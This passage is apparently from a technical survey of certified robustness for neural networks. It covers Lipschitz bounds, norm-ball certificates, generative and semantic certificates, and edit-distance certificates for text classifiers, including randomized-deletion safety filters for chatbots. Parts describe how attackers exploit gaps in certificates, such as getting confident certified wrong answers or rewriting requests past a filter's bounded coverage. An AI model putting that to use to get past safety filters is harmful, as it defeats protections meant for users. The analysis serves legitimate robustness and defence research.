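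Before deployment, engineers can compute local certificates only for the inputs they already have, so a future input is covered only if it falls close enough to one of those. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that balls around known inputs cover very little of the region around the data. Suppose the data lie on a flat manifold of dimension 10 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the known inputs form a grid so dense that balls of radius δ around them cover the whole manifold. By their formula, these balls fill less than 4 trillionths of the region within δ of the manifold. This is because most of that region's volume is near its outer edge, where a point is within δ of a known input only if it is almost directly above one.

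A system can avoid this problem by computing a local certificate for each input it receives. Timings from Leino and colleagues suggest this is practical for a small network. The system also needs a safe response for inputs that fail certification. Even then, a local constant does not limit the score at a distant untested input, because bounding that score requires a constant that holds along the whole line between a tested input and the untested one.

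### Only confident inputs

The confidence-based definitions of global robustness exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence, but this doesn't necessarily exclude off-manifold inputs. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, WideResNet-28-10, gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. The resulting images had a participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions they effectively span, of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with 10 for real photographs of one class.

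This figure is high partly because the search started from random noise, which varies almost equally in every direction. Images that the search moved only a short way would keep a high participation ratio. The result still shows that confident inputs exist throughout the space, and it also holds for larger images. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and about as high when the text was gibberish.

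Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because the inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class fill so much of the space that every image lies close to some of them. Their tests on 18 networks confirm part of this, since networks whose confident inputs had a lower dimension were more accurate under attack. Their toy model supports this trend, but not the claim that images lie so close to these inputs. It treats the confident inputs as an ellipsoid and puts a random image at a squared distance of about 50 from it. That is a distance of about 7, or 50 times the usual radius of 36/255.

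Restricting a claim to confident inputs still leaves in many inputs that never occur, and it may exclude many real ones. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%. A proof about such a network that covered only inputs with at least 90% confidence would exclude most real photographs. For CLIP, they required an image to match a description with a score of at least 0.6, but natural photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description.

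If enough real inputs exceed the confidence threshold and the system refuses to answer below it, such a claim covers small attacks on the inputs that matter, without anyone having to describe the data manifold. If the system answers below the threshold, an attacker can use those inputs, which the claim exempts.

### Guarantees for a distribution

A probabilistic guarantee limits how often failures occur on inputs from a stated source. If each input fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. Engineers who test n inputs and see no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If "failure" means a wrong class or a certified radius below 36/255, this is a statistical version of certified robust accuracy, and it covers the worst small change to a typical input.

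Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, show that such a claim can miss nearby errors when it concerns only the sampled inputs themselves. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points, so its error rate is below 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. A search that stayed on the spheres still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

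Another of their networks had an ellipsoidal boundary described by 500 coefficients. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires, yet its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take about 3,000 years to find one error, but an attacker can search for errors without relying on random inputs.

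Gilmer and colleagues also prove that rare errors cannot all be far away. On the inner sphere, a classifier with an error rate of 1% has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about 0.10. With an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is about 0.23. This holds for every classifier, so no method of training or proof can produce larger average certified radii on this task at those error rates. (Each sphere has dimension 499 in a space of 500, so the numbers do not carry over to photographs.)

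A distributional guarantee suits wear, weather and sensor noise if the engineers have sampled them in proportion to how often they occur. It is weak against an attacker who can choose the starting image, and against changes in the environment. Bounds that replace the worst-case values inside a network with the largest values seen on sample data have the same weaknesses.

### Guarantees within a generative model

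A generative model G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. Engineers can try to prove that the classifier gives the same class to G(z′) for every code z′ within a distance η of z. If the classifier has a Lipschitz bound L and the generator has a bound K, the product L · K limits how fast the classifier's scores change with the code. The certified radius in the latent space is the margin divided by (√2 · L · K).

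Such a proof can cover large, meaningful changes, like a bolder pen stroke, that may be far beyond any useful radius in colour values. But K may be large. Xiao and colleagues attribute the distance between their altered images and the originals to the generators' large Lipschitz constants.

The proof also depends on how well the generator matches reality. Stutz and colleagues found that some of their generated letters were malformed and most of the altered faces were not very realistic. A proof over these generators would therefore cover some images that never occur and could miss others that do. The proof further assumes that changing the code leaves the image's true class unchanged.

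The claim does not cover ordinary adversarial examples that the generator cannot produce. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, to withstand attacks that alter a generator's latent codes. Its ImageNet accuracy was 27.5% under those attacks but 0.03% under ordinary attacks, which make small changes to the image itself. A second ResNet-50, trained against ordinary attacks, scored 38.9% under those and 7.2% under latent attacks. The two kinds of attack differ in size, so the percentages don't show which is more dangerous, but robustness to one did not bring robustness to the other.

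The generator also inherits the gaps in its training data. If the training data has no photo of the factory worker in a light jacket, there may be no latent code for that image, in which case a proof over all latent codes would not cover it.

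## Does a small distance between images mean a small change in meaning?

All changes of the same length count equally in a norm ball, but one may be invisible while another turns a 3 into a 5. The lighter jacket in the robot example moved the image by 2.08, far beyond the usual certified radius, although it made no difference to what the robot should do. Conversely, two images a short distance apart can require different answers.

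### How much change fits inside a certified radius?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks that classify photographs, has 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by the same amount a moves the image by a · √150,528, or about 388a. With values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 therefore allows a change of about 1/388 in every value. Stored images change only in whole steps of 1/255, and 1/388 is about 0.66 of a step. An attacker within this radius can therefore alter at most 65,025 values (43%) by one step each.

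The attacker doesn't gain much by concentrating the change on a few pixels either. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1 and moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the ball of radius 1. Within that radius, the attacker could turn one black pixel medium grey.

The table gives the certified robust accuracy that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt at each radius. The last column shows how much each colour value would change, in steps of 1/255, if the largest radius in the row were spread evenly over all colour values. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

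| Test images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 | Steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – | 1.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% | 0.66 |

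Hu and colleagues state neither the image size nor the range of the colour values, so the conversion for ImageNet assumes 224 by 224 pixels and values from 0 to 1. The image size is the one used in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), from which they adapt the overall structure of their network. They write radii as fractions of 255, which suggests the range of 0 to 1. If the values ran from 0 to 255 instead, a radius of 1 would allow a change of only 1/388 of a step in every value.

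The same radius also allows a smaller change per value on a larger image. Spread evenly, 36/255 is 0.65 of a step per value on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.09 of a step on a 224 by 224 image. A radius of 1 on the larger image allows almost the same change per value as 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

Some of the difficulty on ImageNet comes from the labels. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* points out that photographs often show several meaningful objects, so requiring one robust label is problematic. If a picture shows a dog on a sofa and both are classes, slightly altering it might reasonably change the answer from one to the other.

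### Harmless changes outside the ball

Raising every value in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness step moves the image by 1.52. Nobody would see the difference, yet the new image lies outside a ball of radius 1 around the original. Brightening it by ten steps, as might happen when a cloud passes, moves it by 15.2.

Shifting an image can produce even larger distances. If the left half of an image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel completely changes the colour of one column of 224 pixels, so the distance is √(224 · 3), or about 25.9. Even if the halves differ by only ten steps of 1/255, the distance is 1.02. The same shift of a chequerboard with one-pixel squares changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. A person would still see the same chequerboard, but the distance is 388, the largest possible between two images of this size.

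A rotation by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about two pixels, so it has similar effects.

A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't rule out errors in any of these cases, and ordinary networks do make such errors. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), all the networks lost accuracy steadily as test images were rotated by up to 20°. A design change that made the networks steadier under shifts did not help much with rotation or scaling. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a network that mistook a rotated milk can for a cocktail shaker.

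An attacker can use this gap to obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images in ways that are hard to see but large in norm, mostly by making smooth areas slightly lighter or darker. Their main target was randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a radius that holds with high probability. On CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.5, the classifier gave the altered images wrong classes with an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images. A defender who trusted only predictions with a large radius would have favoured the altered images.

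The effect was weaker on ImageNet. At the lowest noise level, altered and unaltered images had about the same average radius. At a noise level of 0.5, the altered images had a smaller average radius, 0.38 against 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes there, so a full search might have found stronger cases.

They stress that the certificates remain correct. Balls with different classes cannot overlap, so an attack that moves an image from a correct prediction with a radius of 0.47 to a wrong one with a radius of 0.65 must cover a distance of at least 1.12. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by only six brightness steps covers more than that. But the experiment does not show how easily such subtle changes could push an image deep into a wrong class of a 1-Lipschitz network.

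### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Small changes to an image that alter its meaning cause a different problem, because the certificate can guarantee that the classifier keeps a label that is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if people give it a new label while the classifier keeps the old one. They looked for such images in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits.

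They used the maximum norm and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 random test digits, a program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits to find a similar one. It then blended the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

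The program succeeded on 37% of its digits, and the hand edits succeeded on 88%. Disagreement among the raters can't explain these results, because they all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The researchers then tested a published network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at exactly this limit. On all 100 of the program's images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the people 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. These agreement rates are close to the shares of images that people still read as the original digit, 63% and 12%, so the network missed nearly all the changes of meaning.

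Suppose the network correctly reads an image as a 3, and a certificate guarantees that its answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.4. If someone finds an image within this limit that people read as a 5, the network must still read it as a 3, which is wrong. The certificate and the people's answer together prove this error without anyone running the network on the second image. Yet certified robust accuracy counts the original image as a success.

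The certificate in this experiment came from tracking the range of values inside the network, not from a Lipschitz bound. The argument depends only on the certified ball, so the same conclusion would hold for a ball certified by a Lipschitz bound.

A limit of 0.4 is also very large under the maximum norm. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. If two digits from different classes both had a certified radius of 0.5, the classifier would have to assign the grey image to both classes, which is impossible. The radius in the experiment was four fifths of this 0.5 limit.

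For photographs, certified radii are much smaller than the distances at which Tramèr and colleagues changed an image's meaning. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at a distance of 22. Random noise at the same distances was imperceptible. They expect this mismatch between distance and meaning to become visible on such images only once networks are robust at larger distances.

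But some tasks depend on small, faint details. Suppose a network checks medical scans of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as colour images, where disease appears as a spot of 5 by 6 pixels that is lighter than its surroundings by 0.1. The spot covers 30 pixels with three colour values each, so adding it to a clear scan changes 90 values and moves the image by √(90 · 0.01), or about 0.95. If the network classified the clear scan as "healthy" with a certified radius of 1, the certificate would prove that it also classifies the scan with the spot as healthy.

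### The trouble with a single radius

Tramèr and colleagues show that a radius too small for any change of meaning can leave images with the same meaning unprotected. For an image x, let s be the distance to the nearest image with a different correct label. If the norm does not match meaning around x, some image with the same label as x lies farther away than s, as the brightened and shifted images do. A radius no larger than s does not cover that image, so the network may misclassify it, while any larger radius forces the network to misclassify the nearest image with a different label.

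This seriously limits what a norm ball can cover, but it is not an objection to small certificates. Certifying a radius below s at every image does not force the classifier to make errors. Harmless changes larger than that radius need some other kind of evidence.

Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that training for robustness makes networks ignore meaningful changes even at small radii. On images whose label had changed under a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while the two networks most robust under the maximum norm never did. This sample is small, because the program had changed the label on only 21 of its 100 digits at this limit. But they also trained a series of networks against increasingly large attacks, and the more robust networks agreed with people less often on these images.

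Ordinary tests don't reveal this because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, with nearly every pixel close to black or white, so even a huge test set from the same source might contain none of the altered images. A network can also rely on patterns that hold only in such tidy data. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether people would read a shape as an 8, but it predicts the 8s in MNIST fairly well, and small changes to the pixels barely affect it. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but the networks trained against large attacks still did worse than an ordinary network.

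*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, contains an example that can be calculated exactly. The inputs are points on the two spheres in 500 dimensions from Gilmer and colleagues, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures the length of an input while ignoring ten of its coordinates, then compares the result with a threshold. It is almost perfectly accurate on random test points.

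At a typical point on the inner sphere, the ignored coordinates have a squared length of 10/500, or 0.02, and the visible ones have 0.98. On the outer sphere, the total squared length is 1.69, so an attacker can reach it by raising the squared length of the ignored coordinates to 0.71. This increases their length from 0.14 to 0.84 and moves the point by 0.70. The classifier's score doesn't change, so it still assigns the point to the inner sphere.

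This score is 1-Lipschitz, since dropping coordinates never increases a distance. With a threshold of 1.14, halfway between the typical scores of the two spheres, the certified radius is about 0.15 both at the original point and at the moved point, where the classifier is wrong. A smaller Lipschitz bound or a larger margin would not make the classifier use the coordinates it drops. Ruling out this error would require a proof that the score changes by at least some amount when the meaning changes, and a Lipschitz bound only limits how much the score can change.

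### Certificates for named transformations

Engineers can try to prove that an image's predicted class stays the same over a whole range of one transformation, such as rotations of up to 10°, instead of under all small changes. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) lists several such systems, including DeepG and GeoRobust, which start from the formula for a geometric transformation. Another simple method, which uses a global Lipschitz bound, is to check the image at closely spaced settings of the transformation and use the certified radius at each setting to cover the gap to the next.

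For example, engineers might run the network on 21 versions of a 224 by 224 image, from ten brightness steps darker to ten steps brighter, and find that each version gets the same class with a certified radius of at least 1. Neighbouring versions are 1.52 apart, so any brightness in between is within 0.76 of a version they checked. The class therefore stays the same over the whole range, even if noise or an attack changes the image by up to a further 0.24. This proof covers images more than 15 away from the original.

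Rotation needs more checks. If each pixel on the border of the half-black, half-white image takes a shade of grey according to how much of it is white, a radius of 1 covers a rotation of about 0.034° in either direction, so a range of ±10° takes about 300 checks. A photograph with more edges would need more. The numbers multiply when transformations occur together, so rotation and brightness would take more than 6,000 checks, and five transformations with 100 settings each would take ten billion.

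The engineers also have to decide which transformations preserve the right answer. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 10°, but after 180° it is a 9, so a certificate that the network answers "6" at every angle would prove that it makes an error. An arrow on a road sign points in a different direction after a rotation of 90°, while a picture of an orange hardly changes at any angle. The permitted range therefore depends on the class, which the network is supposed to determine. The certificate also doesn't cover transformations that the engineers left out, such as the distortion from a drop of water on the lens.

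### Sets of changes learned from data

Many changes have no convenient formula. For these, engineers can again use the latent codes of a generative model, now trained on pairs of images that show the same scene under different conditions, such as a street in sunshine and in rain. The model turns an image x and a code z into a variant G(x, z). The learned perturbation set consists of all variants of x with codes up to a chosen length.

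Along any straight line through its input space, the output of a network built from ReLUs and matrices consists of straight pieces joined at a finite number of bends. ExactLine calculates each bend on the line between two images and then finds every point where the class changes. According to Yang and colleagues, ApproxLine and GCERT extend this approach to the latent codes of generators and certify changes such as weather or facial features. Yang and colleagues also say that these generators need substantial training data for each kind of change.

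A straight line between two images is a poor model of a real change, because the image halfway along it is just the two overlaid. Yang and colleagues used AI models to generate series of images in which, for example, a flower gradually changes shape, and calculated over what share of the change a classifier keeps its answer. They compared this with the share along the straight line that ExactLine uses. The two shares differed by 19.3 percentage points on average for changes of flower shape, and by 8.4 points for colours that occur in the flower collection. They differ even though ExactLine's proof is exact along the line, because the line does not follow the change that people care about.

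With a learned set, the corresponding question is whether the set contains the real variant. Suppose the true rainy photograph differs slightly from the nearest image the generator can produce. The proof still covers the photograph if the network's certified radius at the generated image is larger than the distance between the two. But on a 224 by 224 image, a radius of 1 requires the typical error per colour value to be below 0.66 of a step, so the reconstruction must be nearly perfect. If the engineers accept a worse match because the images look alike, they are relying on their own judgement of similarity rather than on the proof.

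The length limit on the code is also a choice. A small limit may leave out heavy rain, and a large one may include rain so dense that the street sign is unreadable. No answer is right for an unreadable sign, so a proof that the network keeps its answer is worthless in that case.

### Distances between features

A third approach measures the distance between the features an encoder extracts from images, in the hope that images with similar meanings have similar features. Yang and colleagues apply this to CLIP, whose encoders turn each image and each text into a vector of length 1. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image vector.

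To describe a change, they write two texts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two text vectors span a plane. They split the image vector into a part within this plane and a part perpendicular to it, then rotate the first part from its original angle towards the second text and leave the other unchanged. At angle φ, the gap between the scores of two classes is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

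where A and B come from the part in the plane and C from the perpendicular part. Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which one class can overtake another. For one photograph of a gyoza, the predicted class stays the same for the first 77% of the change towards "triangular" and then becomes samosa.

The path exists only among the features, and there is no guarantee that a photograph of a triangular gyoza would lie on it. Yang and colleagues therefore allow the real features to be up to δ away. The class c at a point on the path remains certified if its lead over every rival j is greater than

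δ · ‖u_c − u_j‖,

where u_c and u_j are the text vectors of the two classes. This is the familiar certified radius, with ‖u_c − u_j‖ as the Lipschitz constant of the score gap.

The paper defines δ as a limit on the distance between an image vector and the vector of a matching text, but uses chosen values instead of measured ones. Salvatore and colleagues reported that photographs typically score about 0.3 in CLIP against a simple description. Two vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.3 are √(2 − 0.6), or about 1.18, apart. Because the image vector has length 1, the gap between two scores can never be larger than ‖u_c − u_j‖, so no point can satisfy the condition unless δ is below 1. If δ were set to the typical distance of 1.18, the method would certify nothing.

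That may be too harsh, because the path starts at a real photograph, and the features of an altered photograph could be much closer to the original's features than to those of any text. But someone would have to measure this for each kind of change. Yang and colleagues warn that the bound becomes conservative when image and text vectors lie far apart.

The tests on real photographs give mixed support. Across eight collections, the path from the two texts usually matched the reference better than ExactLine did. For aircraft seen from different viewpoints, neither was close: the text path differed from the reference by an average of 26.8 percentage points, and ExactLine by 31.9. For aircraft against different backgrounds, the text path did worse than ExactLine, with an average difference of 14.9 points compared with 13.0. CLIP also ranked the reference photographs by how well they matched the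 text, so the comparison partly tests CLIP against its own ranking.

A feature certificate alone does not cover pixel attacks, because a tiny change to the image might move the features a long way. If the encoder has a Lipschitz bound K, dividing the certified radius in feature space by K gives a certified radius in pixel space, which has all the limits of a norm ball.

An encoder can also discard the meaning before any distance is calculated. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an encoder that turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This removes most small disturbances, so a classifier that uses the encoder is very robust under the maximum norm. But they also show images of a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to people and become identical after this step. The distance between their features is then zero, so any classifier that uses only these features must give both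 images the same label.

A distance without such faults would be hard to design. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. Given such a distance, one can keep a single labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example, which is always correct. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

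But their definition requires all photographs of dogs to be closer to one another than to any photograph of a cat. A certificate requires much less, only that the right answer stays the same within a ball around each image. For the medical scans, radiologists could state the smallest and faintest spot that matters, and engineers could calculate how far it moves the image. If that distance is 0.95, as above, they can certify at a radius of 0.5 without forcing the network to overlook such a spot, provided the radiologists were right about which spots matter.

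## What does a bound mean when inputs are text?

A photograph can be made slightly brighter and still be a photograph, but no text lies halfway between "5 mg" and "6 mg". Neural networks compute with numbers, so a language model first converts each text into vectors. A Lipschitz bound can use either the distance between these vectors or a distance between the texts themselves. The first kind limits how much the output can change for a given change in the vectors, and the second limits how much it can change for a given edit to the text.

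### Points that correspond to no text

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, and the network receives these vectors in order. With 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, a sentence of ten tokens becomes a point in a space of 7,680 dimensions. Only 50,000¹⁰ points in this space, or about 10⁴⁷, correspond to texts, but a bound over the whole space has to hold at every point.

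Let δ be the smallest distance between any two vectors in the table. Replacing k tokens moves the sentence by at least δ√k, because the squared changes add up, so a norm ball with a radius below δ contains no other text of the same length. If the software pads shorter texts with a special token, that token's vector counts as another entry in the table. Among text inputs of that length, a certificate with such a radius covers only the original sentence, and anyone could find the network's answer to that sentence by running it once. The rest of the ball matters only if someone can feed vectors into the network directly.

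A larger radius includes other texts, but not necessarily ones that mean the same thing as the original. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, and "increase" and "decrease" appear in similar contexts despite their opposite meanings.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes a related problem with methods that track the range of values inside a network. If an attacker may replace any one character in a 50-character text, using an alphabet of 60, there are 2,950 possible altered texts. A box that covers them must allow every character at every position, so it contains all 60⁵⁰ texts of that length, almost 10⁸⁹. No useful classifier gives all of them the same answer. Earlier work mostly avoided this problem by allowing only replacements from short lists of synonyms.

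### Regions of vectors and sets of sentences

Some systems, such as CLIP, use an encoder to turn a whole sentence into a single vector. A proof can then cover a region around the vector of a known sentence. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) studies how many sentences such regions contain. It uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent. Nobody can list the sentences in a region, because the encoder does not turn vectors back into sentences.

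The two tasks have a safety purpose. One dataset holds 6,800 questions, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a robot. The other holds 2,917 queries, about half of them medical. A small two-layer classifier received 30 numbers per sentence and had to recognise the robot questions or the medical queries. It was about 94% accurate on test sentences from each dataset.

The researchers then drew a cube around every known sentence in the target class and used a verification program to try to prove that the classifier gave the same answer throughout the cube. To test how many new sentences the cubes would contain, they automatically altered the known ones with typing errors, missing or repeated words, changed word order and similar edits. *NLP Verification* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports the full results. For cubes that extend 0.005 in each direction,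 the proof succeeded for 88.67% of the robot questions and 97.86% of the medical queries. But these cubes contained only 1.95% of the 144,500 altered robot questions and ten (0.09%) of the 11,209 altered medical queries.

Cubes ten times as wide contained 38.47% and 28.49% of the altered sentences, but the proof succeeded for none of the robot questions and 5% of the medical queries. Choosing cubes by the proofs' success rate alone would favor the small ones, which cover almost nothing that a user might type.

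Changing the shape of the regions helped. The researchers altered each sentence several times and drew a box around the resulting vectors, rotated to fit them closely. For robot questions, boxes built from word-level alterations contained 47.67% of the new sentences, although together they filled less than 10⁻²² of the box around all the training sentences. Nearly all of that larger box therefore contains no such questions. However, the 47.67% includes sentences in boxes that were not verified, and even the more exact of two verification programs could verify only 11.69% of the boxes.

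Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier on the worst points in each region, added rewordings by a language model, and dropped rewordings whose vectors were too far from the original's. The verified regions then contained 70.6% of the altered medical queries and 21.65% of the altered robot questions. This is progress, but the same kinds of automatic alteration produced both the regions and the test sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the regions cover questions that users phrase in ways the software would not generate.

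A region can also contain sentences of another class. At most 0.09% of the regions for robot questions, or about 3 in 3,400, contained a known sentence of the other class, such as "You a liar". If the proof succeeds for a region containing that remark, the classifier provably treats it as a question about whether it is talking to a robot. The 0.09% figure counts only sentences the researchers had, and it misses cases where an alteration changed the correct label before they drew the region. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences and judged that about 88% and 85% of the alterations kept the correct label, but they often disagreed about which ones. The researchers had already ruled out negation as an alteration for the medical queries, because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

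Casadio and colleagues propose putting the verified classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter that would send critical questions to a simpler system with fixed answers. They suggest flagging a question if it falls in a verified region or if the classifier recognises it. But flagging everything in a region doesn't require a proof about the classifier there. The filter's protection depends on whether critical questions land in the regions, which only tests with real questions can show.

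### A Lipschitz constant for edits

The alternative is to measure distance between the texts themselves. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the extension theorem applies. Every point within a certified radius is also a text that somebody could write.

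Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LipsLev, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional text classifier under this distance. Each convolutional layer slides a window along the text and computes a new vector at each position from the vectors in the window. The classifier then adds up the vectors from all positions and turns the sum into class scores.

Inserting one letter at the start of a text shifts every later letter by one place, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere, as it did for the shifted chequerboard. LipsLev therefore uses a distance between sequences of vectors that allows for shifts, called the ERP distance. It is the smallest total over all ways of lining up the two sequences, where matching vector a with vector b adds ‖a − b‖ and leaving a vector out adds its length. The distance between (a, b, c) and (b, c) is at most ‖a‖, because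 leaving out a adds ‖a‖ and matching b and c with themselves adds nothing.

The bound then follows the text through the network. In the embedding table, one edit changes the ERP distance by at most M, the larger of two numbers: the length of the longest vector, which limits insertions and deletions, and the largest distance between two vectors, which limits replacements. In a convolutional layer with a window of q positions, each input vector contributes to q output vectors, multiplied each time by a different matrix K₁, …, K_q. A change of size t in one input vector therefore changes the outputs by at most (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · t in total. The ReLU step cannot increase the distance, and neither can adding up the positions. Finally, the gap between the scores of classes y and j changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the change in the sum, where w_y and w_j are the weights of the two classes.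 For a network with one convolutional layer, each edit thus changes the gap by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ · (‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖) · M.

Each further layer multiplies the bound by its own constant. If the margin over a rival class is 2.4 and G = 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.4, so the rival class still scores lower, but a third edit might make it score higher. During training, the researchers divide each layer's output by its constant so that G cannot exceed 1.

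The researchers tested networks with a single convolutional layer on four collections of text. AG-News contains short news items sorted by topic, SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole film reviews. In Fake-News, the task is to judge whether an article is reliable. The table shows the share of texts that the networks classify correctly with zero, one or two edits. For one edit, the researchers could also try every possible change, which gives the exact share. Two edits allow too many changes to try, so they used an attack, which gives an upper limit on the share.

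| Texts | No edits | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.78% | 14.57% | 30.70% | 0.73% |
| IMDB | 60.60% | 46.73% | 8.67% | 35.10% | 0.87% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 78.00% | 71.33% |

On AG-News, the bound fails to certify more than a third of the texts that are in fact robust to one edit. It is fast, though, taking about 0.01 seconds on average where the exhaustive check took 29. The Fake-News figures rest on only 50 articles. (The table uses Euclidean lengths throughout. With another norm, IMDB reached 74.57% without edits and 31.37% certified for one edit.)

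Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG-News, certified items averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single edit changes the meaning of a long text less. The network's design probably also contributes, because the network adds up evidence from every position and one edit can remove only a limited amount.

Keeping the constant low greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, an ordinarily trained network was 87.2% accurate, but with G at about 129, none of its answers had a certificate. The version with G limited to 1 was 66.6% accurate and had certificates for 7.2% of the texts. One network trained instead with a heavy penalty on large G was 56.2% accurate and had certificates for 55.7%. Giving every sentence the same answer also scores 55.7%, so the higher certified share doesn't show that this network is better.

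LipsLev does not cover the transformer, the design behind current language models. Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless their inputs are bounded. They also usually work with tokens longer than one character, and a typing error can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so one character edit may replace several tokens. A certificate would have to bound that effect too. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still described LipsLev as "a first step".

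### Certificates from random deletion

Randomized smoothing, the voting method that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked, can also give edit certificates, and it works with any classifier, including a transformer. For text, the noise deletes each token with probability p. The smoothed score of a class is the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to that class.

Suppose r edits turn one text into another. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every token the edits touched, and the remaining texts then follow the same distribution. Otherwise, the scores can differ by at most 1. A smoothed score can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states this limit, which goes back to work by Huang and colleagues.

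One edit can change the smoothed score by at most 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p = 0.9. This holds for every text and any underlying network, so the smoothed score has a global Lipschitz bound of 1 − p under token-level edit distance. Unlike a LipsLev certificate, the guarantee about a decision holds only with high probability, because the software estimates the score from a sample of copies.

Suppose a chatbot's safety filter works this way with p = 0.9 and flags a dangerous request in 95% of the copies. The request stays flagged as long as 0.95 − (1 − 0.9ʳ) is above 0.5, which holds for up to five edits. Even if the filter flagged every copy, the bound would cover only six edits. Covering 50 edits would require p above 0.986, and on average fewer than three tokens of a 200-token request would then survive in each copy.

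A guarantee that holds for up to five edits covers typing errors and small disguises, but not a fully rewritten request, which users can always submit because they choose every word. The guarantee suits cases where someone else determines most of the text, for instance when an attacker can alter only a few words of a document.

Certificates also differ in which edits they cover. *AdaptDel* (2025), which varies the deletion rate, covers insertions, deletions and replacements. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, measures change by the number of positions at which two texts have different tokens. This leaves out insertions, so a certificate for three changed tokens does not apply when someone adds a single word.

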